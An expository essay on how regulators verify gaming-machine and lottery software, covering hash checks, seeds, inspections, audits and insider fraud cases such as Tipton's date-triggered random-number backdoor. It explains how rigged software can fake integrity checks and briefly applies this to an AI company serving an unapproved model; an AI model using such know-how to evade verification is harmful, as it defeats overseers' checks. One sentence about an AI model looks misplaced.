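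The inspector connects a laptop to the machine with a cable and chooses whether to check the control programs, the data and graphics, or both. The machine reads the files, computes their hashes and sends the hashes to the laptop. In Nevada, the machine must identify each control program by the name used in the program's approval, so the inspector can find the right entry on the certificate.

The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Electronic Gaming Device Authentication* requires the port to be inside the locked cabinet but outside the locked compartment that holds the software, so the inspector does not have to break a seal on that compartment or touch the storage. The check must work without a restart and take no more than 20 minutes.

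The machine must keep the results until the next request or a loss of power, so the inspector does not have to wait beside it. If it took a minute to start each check and another to collect the result, one inspector could cover 20 machines in about 40 minutes, even if each check ran for the full 20 minutes. Waiting for each check to finish before starting the next would take more than seven hours.

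A machine is still out of service for some of this time. In Nevada, an open door stops play and triggers the automatic check, so if the port is inside the cabinet, the machine will already have checked itself by the time the inspector uses GAT.

GAT is only for machines that are working properly, so the inspector needs another method if a machine has locked up with an error or malfunctioned during a disputed jackpot. Many older machines do not support GAT. Missouri exempted those without a communication port, and Toms warns regulators that it may be years before every machine in a casino is compatible.

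### Requests over the network

A casino's monitoring system can request hashes in much the same way without anyone visiting the machine. AGCO requires Ontario's machines to support both this and an on-demand check at the machine, usually done with GAT. The monitoring system must also be able to disable a machine remotely. AGCO's *Verification of Critical Game Software* requires a central game system to check each terminal when it connects and disable it if it repeatedly fails.

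*Integrity Certification Requirements* (2005), from Saskatchewan's regulator, SLGA, sets out a detailed routine for monitoring systems with this feature to follow. The system must check a machine after a power failure, a memory reset or a software change, and whenever the door to the software compartment is closed. It must also check machines daily if they can download programs. If a check takes more than 60 seconds, the system must immediately try again, and it must log a priority security event if no attempt succeeds. The check takes precedence over everything else the machine does, so a player might have to wait a minute or two.

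In Queensland, a machine cannot operate unless it is connected to a controller at the venue, according to the Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *QCOM Protocol* (2013). The state licenses companies to monitor the machines. For machines that use its older protocols, the regulator sends these companies a different seed for each day of the month and the hash that each approved set of software should produce with that seed. The regulator's *Data Requirements for Monitored EGMs* (2025) sets out the format of the lists of seeds and hashes.

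The main advantage of network checks is that they can run more often. A casino that forgot to replace an outdated program might go months without a visit from an inspector, but a daily request would reveal the mistake by the next day. However, the regulator has to trust the network and the monitoring company's server as well as the machine's software. Anyone who controlled that server could record a pass whatever hash the machine returned.

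The Gaming Standards Association has since published a network version of GAT. Its *Gaming Regulators, Suppliers Reap Benefits of New GAT Standards* explains that this version includes commands for getting the expected results from a trusted source. This should reduce copying errors, but the machine still supplies the hash being checked.

### The objection to self-reported hashes

A cheat who replaces the game can also replace the software that answers GAT requests, and make it return the hash of the approved version. Toms acknowledges that some regulators worry about this, but replies that the software that computes the hashes passed an independent external check before installation. He adds that a regulator can require an external check whenever software comes out of service, so a manual check is always possible.

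The first part of this reply does not answer the objection. The check on delivery shows that the software was genuine when it arrived, but an inspector visits the casino to find out whether anyone has changed it since. If American Coin had altered a modern machine after delivery, the earlier check would not have detected the change.

An external check is a better defence, because rigged software cannot interfere with a separate reader. It deters cheating only if regulators check often enough and the operator cannot predict which machines they will check. Checking software only when it leaves service might catch a cheat years too late, or never if the cheat restores the approved program first.

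Toms concedes much of the point when he advises regulators that GAT is not third-party verification, and that they must change any regulations requiring such verification before they can use GAT. He also calls GAT "a complement to, not a replacement for," the traditional method. Using both is sensible because GAT can find wrong versions and crude alterations across a large casino, and inspectors can remove the storage from a smaller number of machines, including any that look suspicious.

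Some regulations blur the distinction. South Dakota Administrative Rules' *Independent integrity checks* requires a check "from an outside source", but the third-party device that performs it may be "embedded within the component's software". Whoever replaces that software can also replace the device, so the check is not outside in any useful sense.

### How a seed helps

A cheat can copy the approved program's SHA-1 value into a rigged program, which returns it when an inspector runs a check. HMAC SHA-1 can prevent this because the inspector can choose a new seed for each check. A different seed produces a completely different result, so a result stored for one seed will fail a check that uses another.

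HMAC processes the seed before the file, so the machine needs the contents of the whole approved file each time. If the machine processed the file first, a cheat could save the state of the calculation at the end of the approved file and continue from there with any new seed.

The seed also has to be long. The New Zealand Gazette's *Casino Operator Requirements Technical Standards* (1994) already required the seed to come from whoever requested the check, but it allowed 15-bit seeds and 16-bit results. With only 32,768 possible seeds, a cheat could store every answer in 64 kilobytes. Queensland's examples for HMAC SHA-1 use 160-bit seeds, which have about 10⁴⁸ possible values. Inspectors can load the seed from a USB stick or enter it as 40 characters, and the machine displays a short check code to reveal typing errors.

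A seed may add no protection to a CRC, the error-detecting code that AGCO still accepts in answer to a network request. A given change to a file flips the same digits of its CRC whatever the starting value of the calculation. If the seed only sets that starting value, a rigged file that matches an approved file of the same length under one seed will match it under every seed, and a cheat could pass the check without altering the software that answers requests. SLGA tried to rule out weak designs by requiring the seed to affect the calculation "in a non-trivial way", but it also gave the CRC as an example of an acceptable technique.

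The checker needs the correct hash for each new seed, which a certificate printed in advance cannot contain. It can compute the hash if it has its own copy of the program. A US patent application describes a server that combines its copy with a seed, computes the hash and sends the seed to the machine so that the machine's hash can be compared with the server's.

Queensland's lists solve the same problem without giving the monitoring companies the software. But the regulator supplies the seeds and answers for the current and next months together, so a leak could give a cheat up to two months of correct answers, which would take very little memory to store.

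Many regulators do not seem to use changing seeds. Toms says it is rare for a jurisdiction to require a non-standard seed, and suggests that any jurisdiction requiring one discuss the extra time and cost with GLI. If the seed is always the standard one, the cheat can store the result for that seed, and HMAC SHA-1 protects against this no better than ordinary SHA-1.

### The machine that keeps a clean copy

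A correct answer to a fresh seed shows that the machine has the contents of the approved file, but it could still be running a different program. A cheat could leave the approved program on the drive, run a rigged version, and hash the approved one whenever an inspector asked. An AI company could do the same by keeping the approved model's weights on disk while serving customers a different one.

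A rigged program may need to store only the parts of the approved program that it changes, not a complete copy. Suppose it changes only the size of the top prize and the code that answers GAT requests. It could hash its own file, substituting the original bytes for the changed ones. Storing those bytes might take only a few kilobytes.

Nevada's search for unintended programs and data could find a second copy of the game if the boot chip runs the search before anything else loads, because a rigged game cannot interfere at that point. But if the search is part of the software that the cheat replaced, the cheat can remove it. Either way, a few hidden kilobytes would be hard to find, because a machine has to store changing data, such as its meters and game history, that has no fixed hash.

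To leave less room for hidden code, the New Zealand Gazette's 2003 *Gaming Machine Software Standards* required manufacturers to fill the unused parts of a memory chip, usually with zeros. An erased EPROM contains ones, which a programmer can change to zeros, but changing them back requires erasing the whole chip with ultraviolet light. A cheat therefore could not add a program to the zero-filled space without erasing and rewriting the chip.

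SLGA instead required the hash to cover blank and unused areas. This would catch an ordinary program hidden there, but rigged software could calculate the hash as if the areas were still blank. Filling them with random data would work better, because the rigged software would have to store that data somewhere to calculate the correct hash.

The New Zealand rules also required a way to check discs and drives without using the machine's own software. An inspector could put a disc in another computer, or start the machine from an external disk and search the whole drive for missing or extra files. Starting from an external disk avoids running a possibly rigged game during the check, provided the boot chip is genuine and starts the inspector's program.

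Physical seals help here. The Queensland Office of Liquor and Gaming Regulation's *Requirements for the Commissioning and Ongoing Provision of Electronic Gaming Machine Services* provides for sealing the cage around the main electronics in venues' machines. Each seal must have a unique number that the regulator can trace to a licensed party, and must show clearly if anyone has opened it. According to the New Zealand Gazette, machines in New Zealand also had to record any opening of the compartment door for at least 14 days, even with the power off. If the door sensor failed, the machine had to behave as if the door were open.

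An intact seal with the right number is good evidence that nobody has replaced the boot chip since the last authorised visit. But it is no evidence against a change made through a cable or the network, and it offers little protection against a technician who is allowed to open the compartment and fit a new seal. Somebody also has to check the number against the record, because a broken seal is easy to replace with one that looks the same.

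Queensland has a more convincing answer to the objection, which combines an external reader with the machine's own hashes. Its rules call a storage device a "parent" if its code runs before the machine can compute and report a hash. The other devices are "children". The check works as follows:

1. The inspector removes the parent chips and checks them on an external reader.
2. The inspector puts them back, starts the machine and enters a seed.
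3. The code on the parent chips hashes the child devices before running any code from them.
4. The inspector compares the result with the expected value.

A rigged game on a child device cannot affect the hash, because none of its code has run by then. Even if the device also held a clean copy of the approved game, the rigged code could not substitute that copy for itself. Testers can confirm that the parent code does not depend on code in the child devices by filling those devices with meaningless data and checking that the machine still computes a hash.

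Manufacturers must put the hashing function as early as possible in the start-up process, so inspectors have fewer chips to remove. The inspector still has to open the sealed compartment and restart the machine, which makes the check slower than GAT. The check also relies on an earlier source code review of the parent chips and on a strong hash. The Queensland regulator warns against using CRCs.

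Extra hardware could still defeat the check, for example by altering the game in memory after the parent code had finished. The inspector therefore has to look at the circuit board as well as the hashes, and can do so only because the machine is in a casino and the inspector has the right to open it.

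## Running inspections, updates and withdrawals

Reading a machine's storage on separate equipment takes time, so inspectors cannot check every machine this way every week. Regulators therefore schedule many of their checks for when someone has had a chance to change the software or would gain from having changed it, and they add random checks in between.

### When inspectors check a machine

The first check comes before anyone can play the machine. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's 2010 audit, *Casino Gaming Regulation*, AGCO verified each new machine before installation and fixed a numbered seal to its main chip. Under the Mississippi Gaming Commission's *Instructions for Completing the GDM Form*, the casino must prepare the machine for this check by setting the value of a credit, the credit limits and the payback version, testing the locks and buttons, and making sure the machine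 can communicate with the monitoring system. The settings matter because one approved program may contain several pay tables, and its hash may be the same whichever one the casino selects.

A repair gives a technician a legitimate reason to open the machine, and so a chance to change the software unnoticed. In British Columbia, only the headquarters of the provincial lottery corporation could switch a machine back on after maintenance, according to the Auditor General of British Columbia's *Managing Gaming Integrity Risks in Casinos* (2005). Headquarters could also check electronically every day that each machine held the correct chip. The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires casinos to keep a list of repairs that replaced any part affecting the outcome of a game. This list can help inspectors decide where to look.

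Moving a machine creates a similar opportunity, since it may spend days in a truck or warehouse with no cameras on it. A check at the new location can detect changes made during the move.

AGCO also verified each large jackpot independently. A cheat who rigs a machine to overpay has to collect the money, and the rigged program may still be in the machine when the prize appears. The inspector should arrive before anyone restarts or opens the machine, because a careful cheat would restore the approved version at the first opportunity.

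A jackpot check does not detect a machine that pays too little. American Coin allegedly blocked the largest payout, so its machines would never have produced the win that triggers a check. Inspectors have to find such machines through complaints, payback figures and random checks. Complaints are weak evidence because most players lose on fair machines too.

Reports of faults found elsewhere can also prompt checks. Manufacturers told AGCO about faults that they or other jurisdictions had found, and AGCO issued 17 critical notices as a result over roughly two fiscal years. Every site the auditors visited had responded by taking the machines out of play or replacing the defective parts.

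### How many machines to check

Suppose a casino has 2,000 machines, ten of them altered, and an inspector checks 200 at random. The first altered machine has an 1,800 in 2,000 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 1,799 in 1,999 chance, and so on down to 1,791 in 1,991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.35, so the inspector misses all ten about 35% of the time and finds at least one about 65% of the time. The table gives the chance of finding at least one altered machine on the same floor:

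| Machines checked | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 200 | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 600 | 30% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are therefore very good at catching an operator who cheats on a large scale, but poor at catching a thief who rigs a single machine. If 300 of American Coin's 1,000 or so machines were altered, as alleged, a random check of just ten would have found at least one about 97% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered machine among 2,000, an inspector would have to check 1,900.

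Checking a new random sample of 200 machines every month raises the chance of finding a single altered machine to 72% over a year. Checking the machines in order would cover all of them in ten months, but the staff would soon notice that a machine was safe to alter once the inspector had finished with it. A regulator could combine the two methods by checking every machine once a year and rechecking some at random.

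These figures assume that the check always detects an altered machine. If a rigged program can answer a GAT request with the approved hash, an inspector could check all 2,000 machines with GAT and find nothing. Removing the storage is more reliable, but at 15 minutes a machine, a sample of 200 would take 50 hours. It makes sense to spend some of those hours on machines with broken seals, recent repairs or unusually low payback, and the rest on machines chosen at random.

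### What auditors have found

Ontario's auditors have examined the province's inspections several times. In 2010, Ontario had about 24,000 slot machines at 27 sites. AGCO had 32 officers at those sites, who aimed to inspect every machine at least once a year. The auditors reviewed four sites for the year to February 2010 and found that officers had inspected every machine at one, about 95% at two and less than 80% at the fourth.

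Officers across the province carried out about 50,000 inspections a year, or roughly two per machine. Many were for new installations, malfunctions or warnings from suppliers, so some machines had several visits while others had none. The annual inspections had found only minor defects, such as loose locks and dead light bulbs. Officers at the casinos the auditors visited could not recall a jackpot on a machine that someone had tampered with. A private laboratory hired by the auditors judged the inspection procedures adequate.

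These results are encouraging, but they do not give a mismatch rate. If all 50,000 inspections had included a software check on a randomly chosen machine, and none had found a mismatch, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1 in 17,000. But the audit does not count software checks separately, and the officers' recollections are less reliable than a record would be.

The auditors found that AGCO recorded each seal's number but did not periodically audit its stock of seals. At one casino, three seals listed as unused were missing from the vault. The officer there accounted for them, but anyone with a spare seal could open a machine, alter it and reseal it.

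AGCO later let casinos repair, change and add machines without waiting for an inspection, as long as they notified it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Alcohol and Gaming Commission of Ontario* (2022) reports that, as a result, there were significantly fewer inspection procedures and more machines needing repair. AGCO also relied more on the provincial lottery corporation's monitoring system, which supplied monthly data on the software in each machine.

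In February 2020, 686 machines on casino floors were not using that system, according to the Auditor General of Ontario (2020). AGCO encouraged its staff to follow up with a casino only if more than 15% of the casino's machines were missing from the system, so on a floor of 2,000, up to 300 machines could be missing without a follow-up. In two-thirds of the reports the auditors sampled, staff had closed the matter because the number missing was below this threshold or because they accepted the casino's explanation. In the rest, staff contacted the casino, but the auditors found no evidence that anyone had inspected the machines.

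A later report, from July 2022, listed 638 incidents of machines being offline. In 173 of them, the record-keeping software had failed and the machine had shut down as designed. In the other 465, communication had failed or the machine did not respond. AGCO considered these low-risk and decided not to inspect any offline machines. It also decided not to resume unannounced inspections, because it could now monitor machines remotely, although it cannot do this while a machine is offline.

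AGCO had not changed its position by the time of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Follow-Up on the 2022 Performance Audit* (2024). The casino in Windsor still could not be monitored remotely, but the lottery corporation expected to connect it by March 2026.

By then AGCO was receiving payback figures every quarter. As of December 2023, 542 machines with more than 100,000 games played had returned less than the required 85%, and 11 of them less than 80%. The auditors wanted AGCO to demand a credible explanation whenever a casino reset a machine. AGCO refused, saying the software prevents casinos from setting the payback below 85%. That may be true of the approved software, but a low payback is a reason to check whether the machine is running the approved software.

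Chance probably explains the results of most of the 542 machines. The three-reel example game, with a calculated payback of 90%, would return less than 85% over 100,000 plays about a quarter of the time. Less volatile games would fall below their calculated payback by that much far less often. An inspector could compare each machine's return with the normal variation for its game and visit the machines whose results chance does not easily explain.

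Mississippi's legislative oversight agency, the PEER Committee, was harsher. It found that the state's gaming commission tested too few of the modifications manufacturers proposed and checked too few machines. The commission also kept such poor records of its approvals that the committee could not tell whether the process was adequate.

Published mismatch rates are hard to find. Without them, outsiders can judge whether a regulator has a sound method and whether its inspectors use it, but not how often the software in casinos differs from the approved version. Regulators could fix this at little expense by publishing the number of software checks, the number of mismatches and the cause of each mismatch.

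### After a mismatch

An inspector who finds the wrong hash has to protect both the players and the evidence. A sound procedure would go roughly like this:

1. Stop play but leave the power on to preserve the working memory.
2. Photograph the screen and record the meters, error messages and game history. A machine in Nevada may keep only its last ten games, so a few test plays could erase the ones that matter.
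3. Copy the working memory if the machine allows it. Then remove the storage, copy it and seal the original in a numbered bag.
4. Compute the hash again with a different reader, in case the first one was faulty.
5. Compare the result with every version the regulator has ever approved, including those that manufacturers have since replaced.

If the hash matches an older approved version, the casino has probably missed an update. The machine's records may show when and why. For server-supplied games, the Nevada Gaming Control Board requires both the server and the machine to log each software change, including the date, the component changed and the reason. Both must keep these entries for at least 90 days, and the machine must keep entries for at least its last 100 changes.

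An old version can also be evidence of fraud. After IGT replaced the faulty Game King programs, anyone who knew how to exploit the fault could have profited by reinstalling one. Its hash would have matched a program regulators had once approved, so an inspector who finds an old version still needs to find out who installed it.

If the hash matches no approved version, an investigator can compare the files byte by byte with the approved copy. A failing drive tends to leave unreadable or scrambled blocks, and the program often will not run. If the program runs perfectly and differs only in its pay table, fraud is much more likely. The investigator would then check every other machine the same technician had opened.

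A regulator sometimes has to act before it knows the cause of a malfunction. When an Ontario slot machine displayed a jackpot of $42 million, all the machines with similar software were out of play within an hour. The cause was a hardware malfunction, so the software check would have found nothing wrong. Two Ontario machines displayed jackpots of that size within two years, although their real top prizes were $40,000 and $300.

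### Approving a change

Manufacturers have to fix faults and want to add features, so regulators need a way to approve changes without starting again. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's Regulation 14 defines a modification as a change to an approved machine that affects the manner or mode of play. This includes changes to the control program and usually changes to the theoretical hold, the share of wagers the casino expects to keep (10% for a game with a 90% payback).

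Decorative artwork is exempt, and so are several other changes:

- replacing a component with another that the regulator has already approved, or rebuilding a machine from approved components
- changing the hold of a mechanical or electromechanical machine, if it still meets the minimum standards
- changing the hold of an electronic machine through a top prize or bonus that an attendant pays directly and the machine does not count.

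The exemption for approved components keeps routine maintenance from overwhelming the Board, but it also allows two machines of the same model to contain different parts. An inspector therefore needs to know every approved combination. Deciding which changes should need approval is harder for an AI model.

Modifications normally need written approval first, but the Chair can approve an emergency fix orally, with a written request to follow within 15 days. The Chair can also waive the minimum standards if a fix for cheating or a malfunction requires it. For example, a manufacturer might need to disable a faulty bonus game immediately, even if that temporarily pushed the payback below 75%. The waiver does not count as approval of the modification.

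Changing a setting can be faster than either route, as it was when casinos turned off the Game King's double-up feature.

The Chair can allow or require field tests of up to 180 days for new and modified machines. A newer scheme, New Innovation Beta, extends this to 270 days for products that are not yet final. The casino must tell players when they are using one of these products. Under either scheme, tests of entirely new machines can run for another 90 days while the Board and Commission consider the application. The manufacturer and the casino may not play the test machine, which stops them from inflating its popularity or collecting its prizes.

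A field test can reveal faults that appear only in ordinary use, but six or nine months may not be long enough to find them. The Game King fault went unnoticed for more than six years.

Regulation 14 sets no deadline for the Chair to decide on a new machine or a modification. During the wait, the manufacturer loses sales and the casino loses any extra money the new game would have earned. Ontario's slot machines took in about 126,000 Canadian dollars each in the year to March 2010, or $345 a day. Assuming a new game would have earned 10% more than the old one, keeping it off 1,000 machines for 30 days would have cost about $1 million in revenue. On these figures, a month's delay can easily cost more than the Board's fees for reviewing a modification.

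### Sending new software to machines

When a server sends new programs to machines, sections 1.130 and 1.140 of the Nevada Gaming Control Board's technical standard set the rules. For a change to the control program, they work like this:

1. The server authenticates the new files before sending them, using a check of at least 160 bits.
2. The machine authenticates the files again before using them.
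3. If the change would erase the machine's accounting meters, the machine first sends a complete set of readings to the casino's accounting system.
4. The machine waits until it has had no play, credits or errors for at least 30 seconds.
5. The machine installs the new program, and both it and the server log the change.

The second authentication protects against files that were tampered with or corrupted on the way from the server. The server must also be able to make a machine check its files at any time, and to disable the machine if any file is invalid. The machine then locks, and the server displays a warning.

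The 30-second wait applies to "active software", which means the games a player can start immediately and anything else whose replacement would interrupt play. The machine does not have to wait if a player asks for a different game, or if the change follows automatically from an event such as a certain number of games played. Even then, it may not change its active software while it has an error.

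These rules stop a casino from changing the game while somebody is playing it. They do not protect a player who cashes out and later returns to the same machine. The server could have replaced the game in the meantime with an approved version that has a lower payback, and a hash check would find nothing wrong. Nevada relies on records instead, and requires the server to be able to list each change of software, pay table or credit value with the machine, the time and the user who made it. In Ontario in 2010, a casino needed AGCO's approval and an inspection to change a machine's payback.

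Downloads speed up both repairs and the spread of mistakes. A server could have replaced the faulty Game King program across a casino in a night, but it could have installed the faulty program just as quickly. A casino can reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and comparing their payouts with the games they record.

### Withdrawing approval

A manufacturer or distributor must tell the Nevada Gaming Control Board within three business days of becoming aware that an approved machine no longer meets the standards, so a company can delay the deadline by being slow to investigate complaints. The duty appears in the section on approving new machines and is not repeated in the sections on modifications, so a manufacturer might argue that it does not apply to a fault introduced by an update.

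Under section 14.220, the Chair can revoke approval of a machine or of a modification to one. The grounds include malfunctions, breaches of the rules, and anything that could harm the state's public policy on gaming. The last could cover a dispute like the one over Universal's near-miss feature.

The Chair must notify the manufacturer immediately, giving the reasons and the date the revocation takes effect. The manufacturer has 20 days to ask the full Board for a review and, if it loses, another 20 days to ask the Commission for one. The revocation stays in force during both reviews, so a manufacturer cannot use them to keep a faulty machine in casinos. If the Chair was wrong, the manufacturer and the casinos lose the machine's earnings in the meantime.

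Section 14.220 lets the Chair publish a list of revoked machines and modifications but does not require the Chair to publish it or to notify casinos, so a casino could keep using a revoked program without knowing. The manufacturer's shipping records help the Board find the machines, and the Board can remove the program from its list of approved software so that the next inspection reports a mismatch. A server can disable the machines connected to it, but an unconnected machine will keep running the revoked program until someone visits it. It will pass its own start-up check every time because the hash stored inside it still matches the program.

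## Guarding against insiders

Checking a machine against a list of approved hashes offers little protection if the person cheating wrote the checking tool, compiled the list or built the software. Insiders rigged an inspection tool in Nevada and the random number generators of several state lotteries. At American Coin, the people accused of cheating owned the company.

### The inspector's laptop

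Ronald Harris, a technician in the electronics division of the Nevada Gaming Control Board, secretly wrote a cheating program for the laptops that the Board's agents used to check that casino slot machines were working properly. The program installed itself when an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the Las Vegas Sun reported, so the agents spread the cheat as they inspected machines. Each affected machine then hit a jackpot whenever a player bet a particular sequence of coins.

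Harris's accomplices collected the jackpots, some of them fairly small. One woman agreed to repay $2,500 to a casino at Lake Tahoe and $4,500 to another in Reno as her share of two wins, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Prosecutors used the tax forms of Harris and three companions to estimate that the illegal jackpots totaled at least $42,000, but said nobody knew the true total.

By late 1994 Harris had found a way to cheat without tampering with the machines, using a program he wrote to predict the results of electronic poker and keno. That December he and an accomplice, Reid McNeal, won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes. They then won a $100,000 keno prize at Bally's Park Place in Atlantic City. The authorities arrested McNeal at the casino before it paid him, and Harris when he landed back in Las Vegas.

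The Las Vegas Sun's *Harris chronology* dates that arrest to 15 January 1995. Harris lost his job within days, but Nevada did not arrest him for the slot machine cheating until 19 December. He pleaded guilty to four counts in August 1996, and in 1998 a judge sentenced him to seven years in prison, with parole possible after a third of that time. He was the first former Nevada gambling regulator listed in the state's "black book" of people barred from casinos.

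The keno win, not a software check, led to Harris's arrest. Another check with one of his laptops would not have found the change, because the laptop was the source of the problem. An inspector with a different reader could have found it, but only by checking the machine after the agent had left.

### The lottery's random numbers

Eddie Tipton rigged lotteries, not casino machines, but his method would work on any game with a random number generator. He worked from 2003 to 2015 for the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit owned by state lotteries. It ran draws for some games and supplied its members with random number generators for others.

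Tipton wrote software, managed network security and reviewed the security of lottery games in nearly three dozen states, according to a *New York Times* article that Artful Living reprinted. He wrote the rigged code years before he became the association's security director, the title most accounts give him. CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots* reports that he held that post only for his last two years there.

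The association's generators were supposed to take a reading of radioactivity from a Geiger counter and use it as the seed for a pseudorandom generator called the Mersenne Twister, so the draw was only as unpredictable as the reading. Tipton altered a library called QVRNG.dll so that it sometimes ignored the Geiger counter. According to Freymiller (2016), in *Criminal Complaint*, which opened Wisconsin's case against him, this happened only when three conditions held:

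- It was day 147, 327 or 363 of the year (27 May, 23 November or 29 December, or a day earlier in leap years).
- It was a Wednesday or a Saturday.
- The draw took place after 8 p.m.

The library then calculated two seeds from facts Tipton knew, such as the game's range of numbers, how many numbers it drew and the computer's name. At all other times the generator worked normally.

Hot Lotto, one of the association's games, normally had 10,939,383 possible results, but on a rigged date it had only a few hundred. Before such a draw, Tipton set a test computer to the draw's date and time, ran the program repeatedly, and wrote down the results. At a dollar a play, anyone with his list could cover nearly all the possible results for a few hundred dollars.

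His brother Tommy won $568,990 in Colorado in November 2005. A friend, Robert Rhodes, collected $783,257.72 after tax from a Wisconsin jackpot in December 2007. Three years later Rhodes lost his nerve while buying tickets for another rigged Wisconsin draw and skipped some of the numbers on the list, including the winning ones. Payouts from the scheme totaled $2.2 million.

Tipton was caught because of a Hot Lotto ticket worth $16.5 million, which he bought at a petrol station in Des Moines in December 2010. The Iowa Lottery refused to pay because the people who presented the ticket would not reveal who had bought it. In 2014 investigators released the shop's security video, and several of Tipton's colleagues recognised his voice.

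A jury convicted him in 2015, before prosecutors had found the code. They suggested that he had used a USB stick to install software that later deleted itself. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of delays in the investigation, according to GGB News' *Supreme Court Overturns Rigging Conviction*. By then prosecutors had agreed to a wider plea deal, and in 2017 a judge sentenced him to up to 25 years.

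The proof came from Wisconsin, which had retired its three generators in 2013 and locked them away intact. Rob Sand, who prosecuted the case in Iowa, said in A&E's *The Hot Lotto Scandal* (2022) that the other machines investigators found from that period had been wiped when they left service. A consultant, Herb Delahanty, recreated the conditions of four suspect draws on the Wisconsin machines and got exactly the winning numbers.

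### What the laboratory examined

Accounts conflict on whether a laboratory reviewed Tipton's code and missed the problem or he swapped the file after the review. Better code review might have stopped him in the first case, but even perfect reviewers would have found nothing in the second.

In 2016 NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal* reported that the code was inserted after a lottery security firm had reviewed the generator. But in his later confession, Tipton said that he inserted the code only once, and that the association shipped machines containing it after GLI had approved the code. Taken literally, this means GLI approved a program that already contained his code.

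The Wisconsin complaint supports the 2016 report. Delahanty compared the library on the machines with the one in the original code and found that they were different files. This is better evidence than the recollection of the man behind the scheme, who liked to describe it as a loophole. But Delahanty seems to have relied on the association's usual practice to infer what the laboratory received, since the complaint refers to the file that "would have been submitted" and mentions no laboratory records.

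Rhodes gave investigators a second-hand account that could reconcile the two versions. According to Rhodes, Tipton said he had compiled the code in front of a video camera while an outside auditor watched online, and had still inserted his own library, with the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. If so, the auditor approved clean code, but the machines shipped with Tipton's library.

It is less clear when the file reached Wisconsin. The generators arrived in 2004, but a lottery employee recalled that Tipton helped update their software in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won. Delahanty's list of altered draws offers some support for the later date. It starts in December 2007, although by the calendar 23 November 2005 and 27 May 2006 were also draw days that met Tipton's date conditions. But the list also omits two later qualifying dates, 23 November 2011 and 26 May 2012, when the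 machines were still in service, so it may be incomplete.

The laboratory therefore probably examined a clean file, though none of these accounts comes from the laboratory. If Rhodes was right about the checksum, the people comparing the files relied on a check that a competent programmer could defeat. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-1 would have exposed the swap, because in 2005 nobody had a practical way to give two different programs the same SHA-1 value.

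Wisconsin could also have found the code without reading it. The calendar repeats every 28 years, so a tester could have set a generator's clock to 9 p.m. on each date in a 28-year period and run 50 draws for each. The total would be about 511,000 draws, far fewer than the 51 million that GLI requests for some games. For a game the size of Hot Lotto, an unrigged generator would repeat a result within the same date's 50 draws about once in the whole test. If a rigged date had 300 possible results, its 50 draws would contain about four repeats. Testing the file that the laboratory had received would not have helped, but Wisconsin kept one of its three generators in reserve and could have tested that one.

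### When the owners are the insiders

Harris and Tipton deceived their employers, but at American Coin, the Nevada slot route operator, the owners themselves were accused. The company's poker machines allegedly could not pay their largest prize. The partners, Frank Romano, his father-in-law and his brother-in-law, settled. Romano paid a fine of $275,000 and the other two paid $362,500 each, according to the Las Vegas Sun.

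Romano later asked the Nevada Gaming Commission to return his licence and money. He argued that the Board had withheld a 1989 memo in which its informant, the programmer Larry Volk, said Romano had taken no part in discussions about the cheating. The state's lawyer replied that Volk had testified only that he did not know whether Romano was aware of the cheating. Investigators can use altered chips to prove that somebody changed the program, but not to prove who in the company ordered it.

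Regulators could not have relied on any procedure inside American Coin to stop its owners, because the owners could have told their staff to ignore it. The Board learned of the alleged scheme from Volk, so regulators also need to give employees a safe way to report their employers.

### Which controls would have worked

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each control would have stopped the cheating if someone had applied it to the software in question.

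| Control | Harris | Tipton | American Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate custody of tools and reference hashes | Probably | Probably | No |
| Two-person administrator access | Possibly | Unlikely | No |
| Access logs | Only as evidence | Only as evidence | No |
| Suitability checks | Unlikely | Possibly | No |
| Recomputation by an outsider | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**Separate custody** means no one person controls both the software and the means of checking it. One team could write the inspection program, another could keep the master copy and its hash, and inspectors could check the program on their laptops against that hash before each visit. Harris would then have needed help from someone outside his team. The Board could also have used equipment that physically could not write to a machine. An AI company would take a similar risk if it let the same employee replace a model and edit the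 list of approved hashes.

Organisations can also combine too many duties. In *Class Action Petition at Law and Jury Demand* (2017), filed in the Iowa District Court for Polk County, lottery players alleged that the association developed common security standards, inspected lottery vendors' sites and built the generators itself. If the laboratory had sent the certified files directly to Wisconsin and the lottery's own staff had installed them, Tipton would have had much less opportunity to substitute his own. The association eventually agreed to pay $4.3 million to players who bought tickets for tainted draws, according to WHDH's *Lottery group settles with winner who sought bigger prize*.

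The Nevada Gaming Control Board requires manufacturers to configure server-based games for **two-person access**, so that nobody can get administrator access unless at least two people are present and taking part. The rule does not cover stand-alone machines. Two-person access makes secret changes harder only if the second person understands what the first is doing. Tipton's colleagues trusted him and relied on his expertise, so a second person in the room would probably have let him carry on. If Rhodes's account is right, an auditor watched Tipton build the software and still missed the swap.

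**Access logs** can help investigators work out who made a change. Nevada requires logs for server-based games to identify anyone who adds, removes or alters a control program on the server, and logs of remote access to list the programs transferred or changed. Such logs would have been useful in Wisconsin, where Tipton sometimes had remote access to the generators for maintenance. But the 90-day minimum for keeping entries about program changes would have been far too short, because Wisconsin's investigators did not take possession of the generators until almost eight years after Rhodes's win. A regulator could keep its own copy of the log, which the administrator could not edit, for as long as the machine exists.

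**Suitability checks** look for signs that a person should not have access at all. The association hired Tipton despite his involvement in a warehouse theft and in stealing software from Sears as a teenager, according to Newser's *How Eddie Tipton Scammed $24M From the Lottery*. A stricter employer might have rejected him, or at least kept him from working alone on the generators. Later checks might also have helped, since he built a $540,000 house on a salary of just under $100,000 and friends wondered how he could afford it.

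These checks have to cover contractors and suppliers' staff, because Tipton never worked for the Wisconsin Lottery. In Nevada, the Board must give licensees a list of people who have been refused a licence or found unsuitable, according to the Nevada Legislature's *AB535*. The list can keep known offenders from changing companies, but it cannot identify someone who has not yet been caught. American Coin's owners, for example, already held gaming licences.

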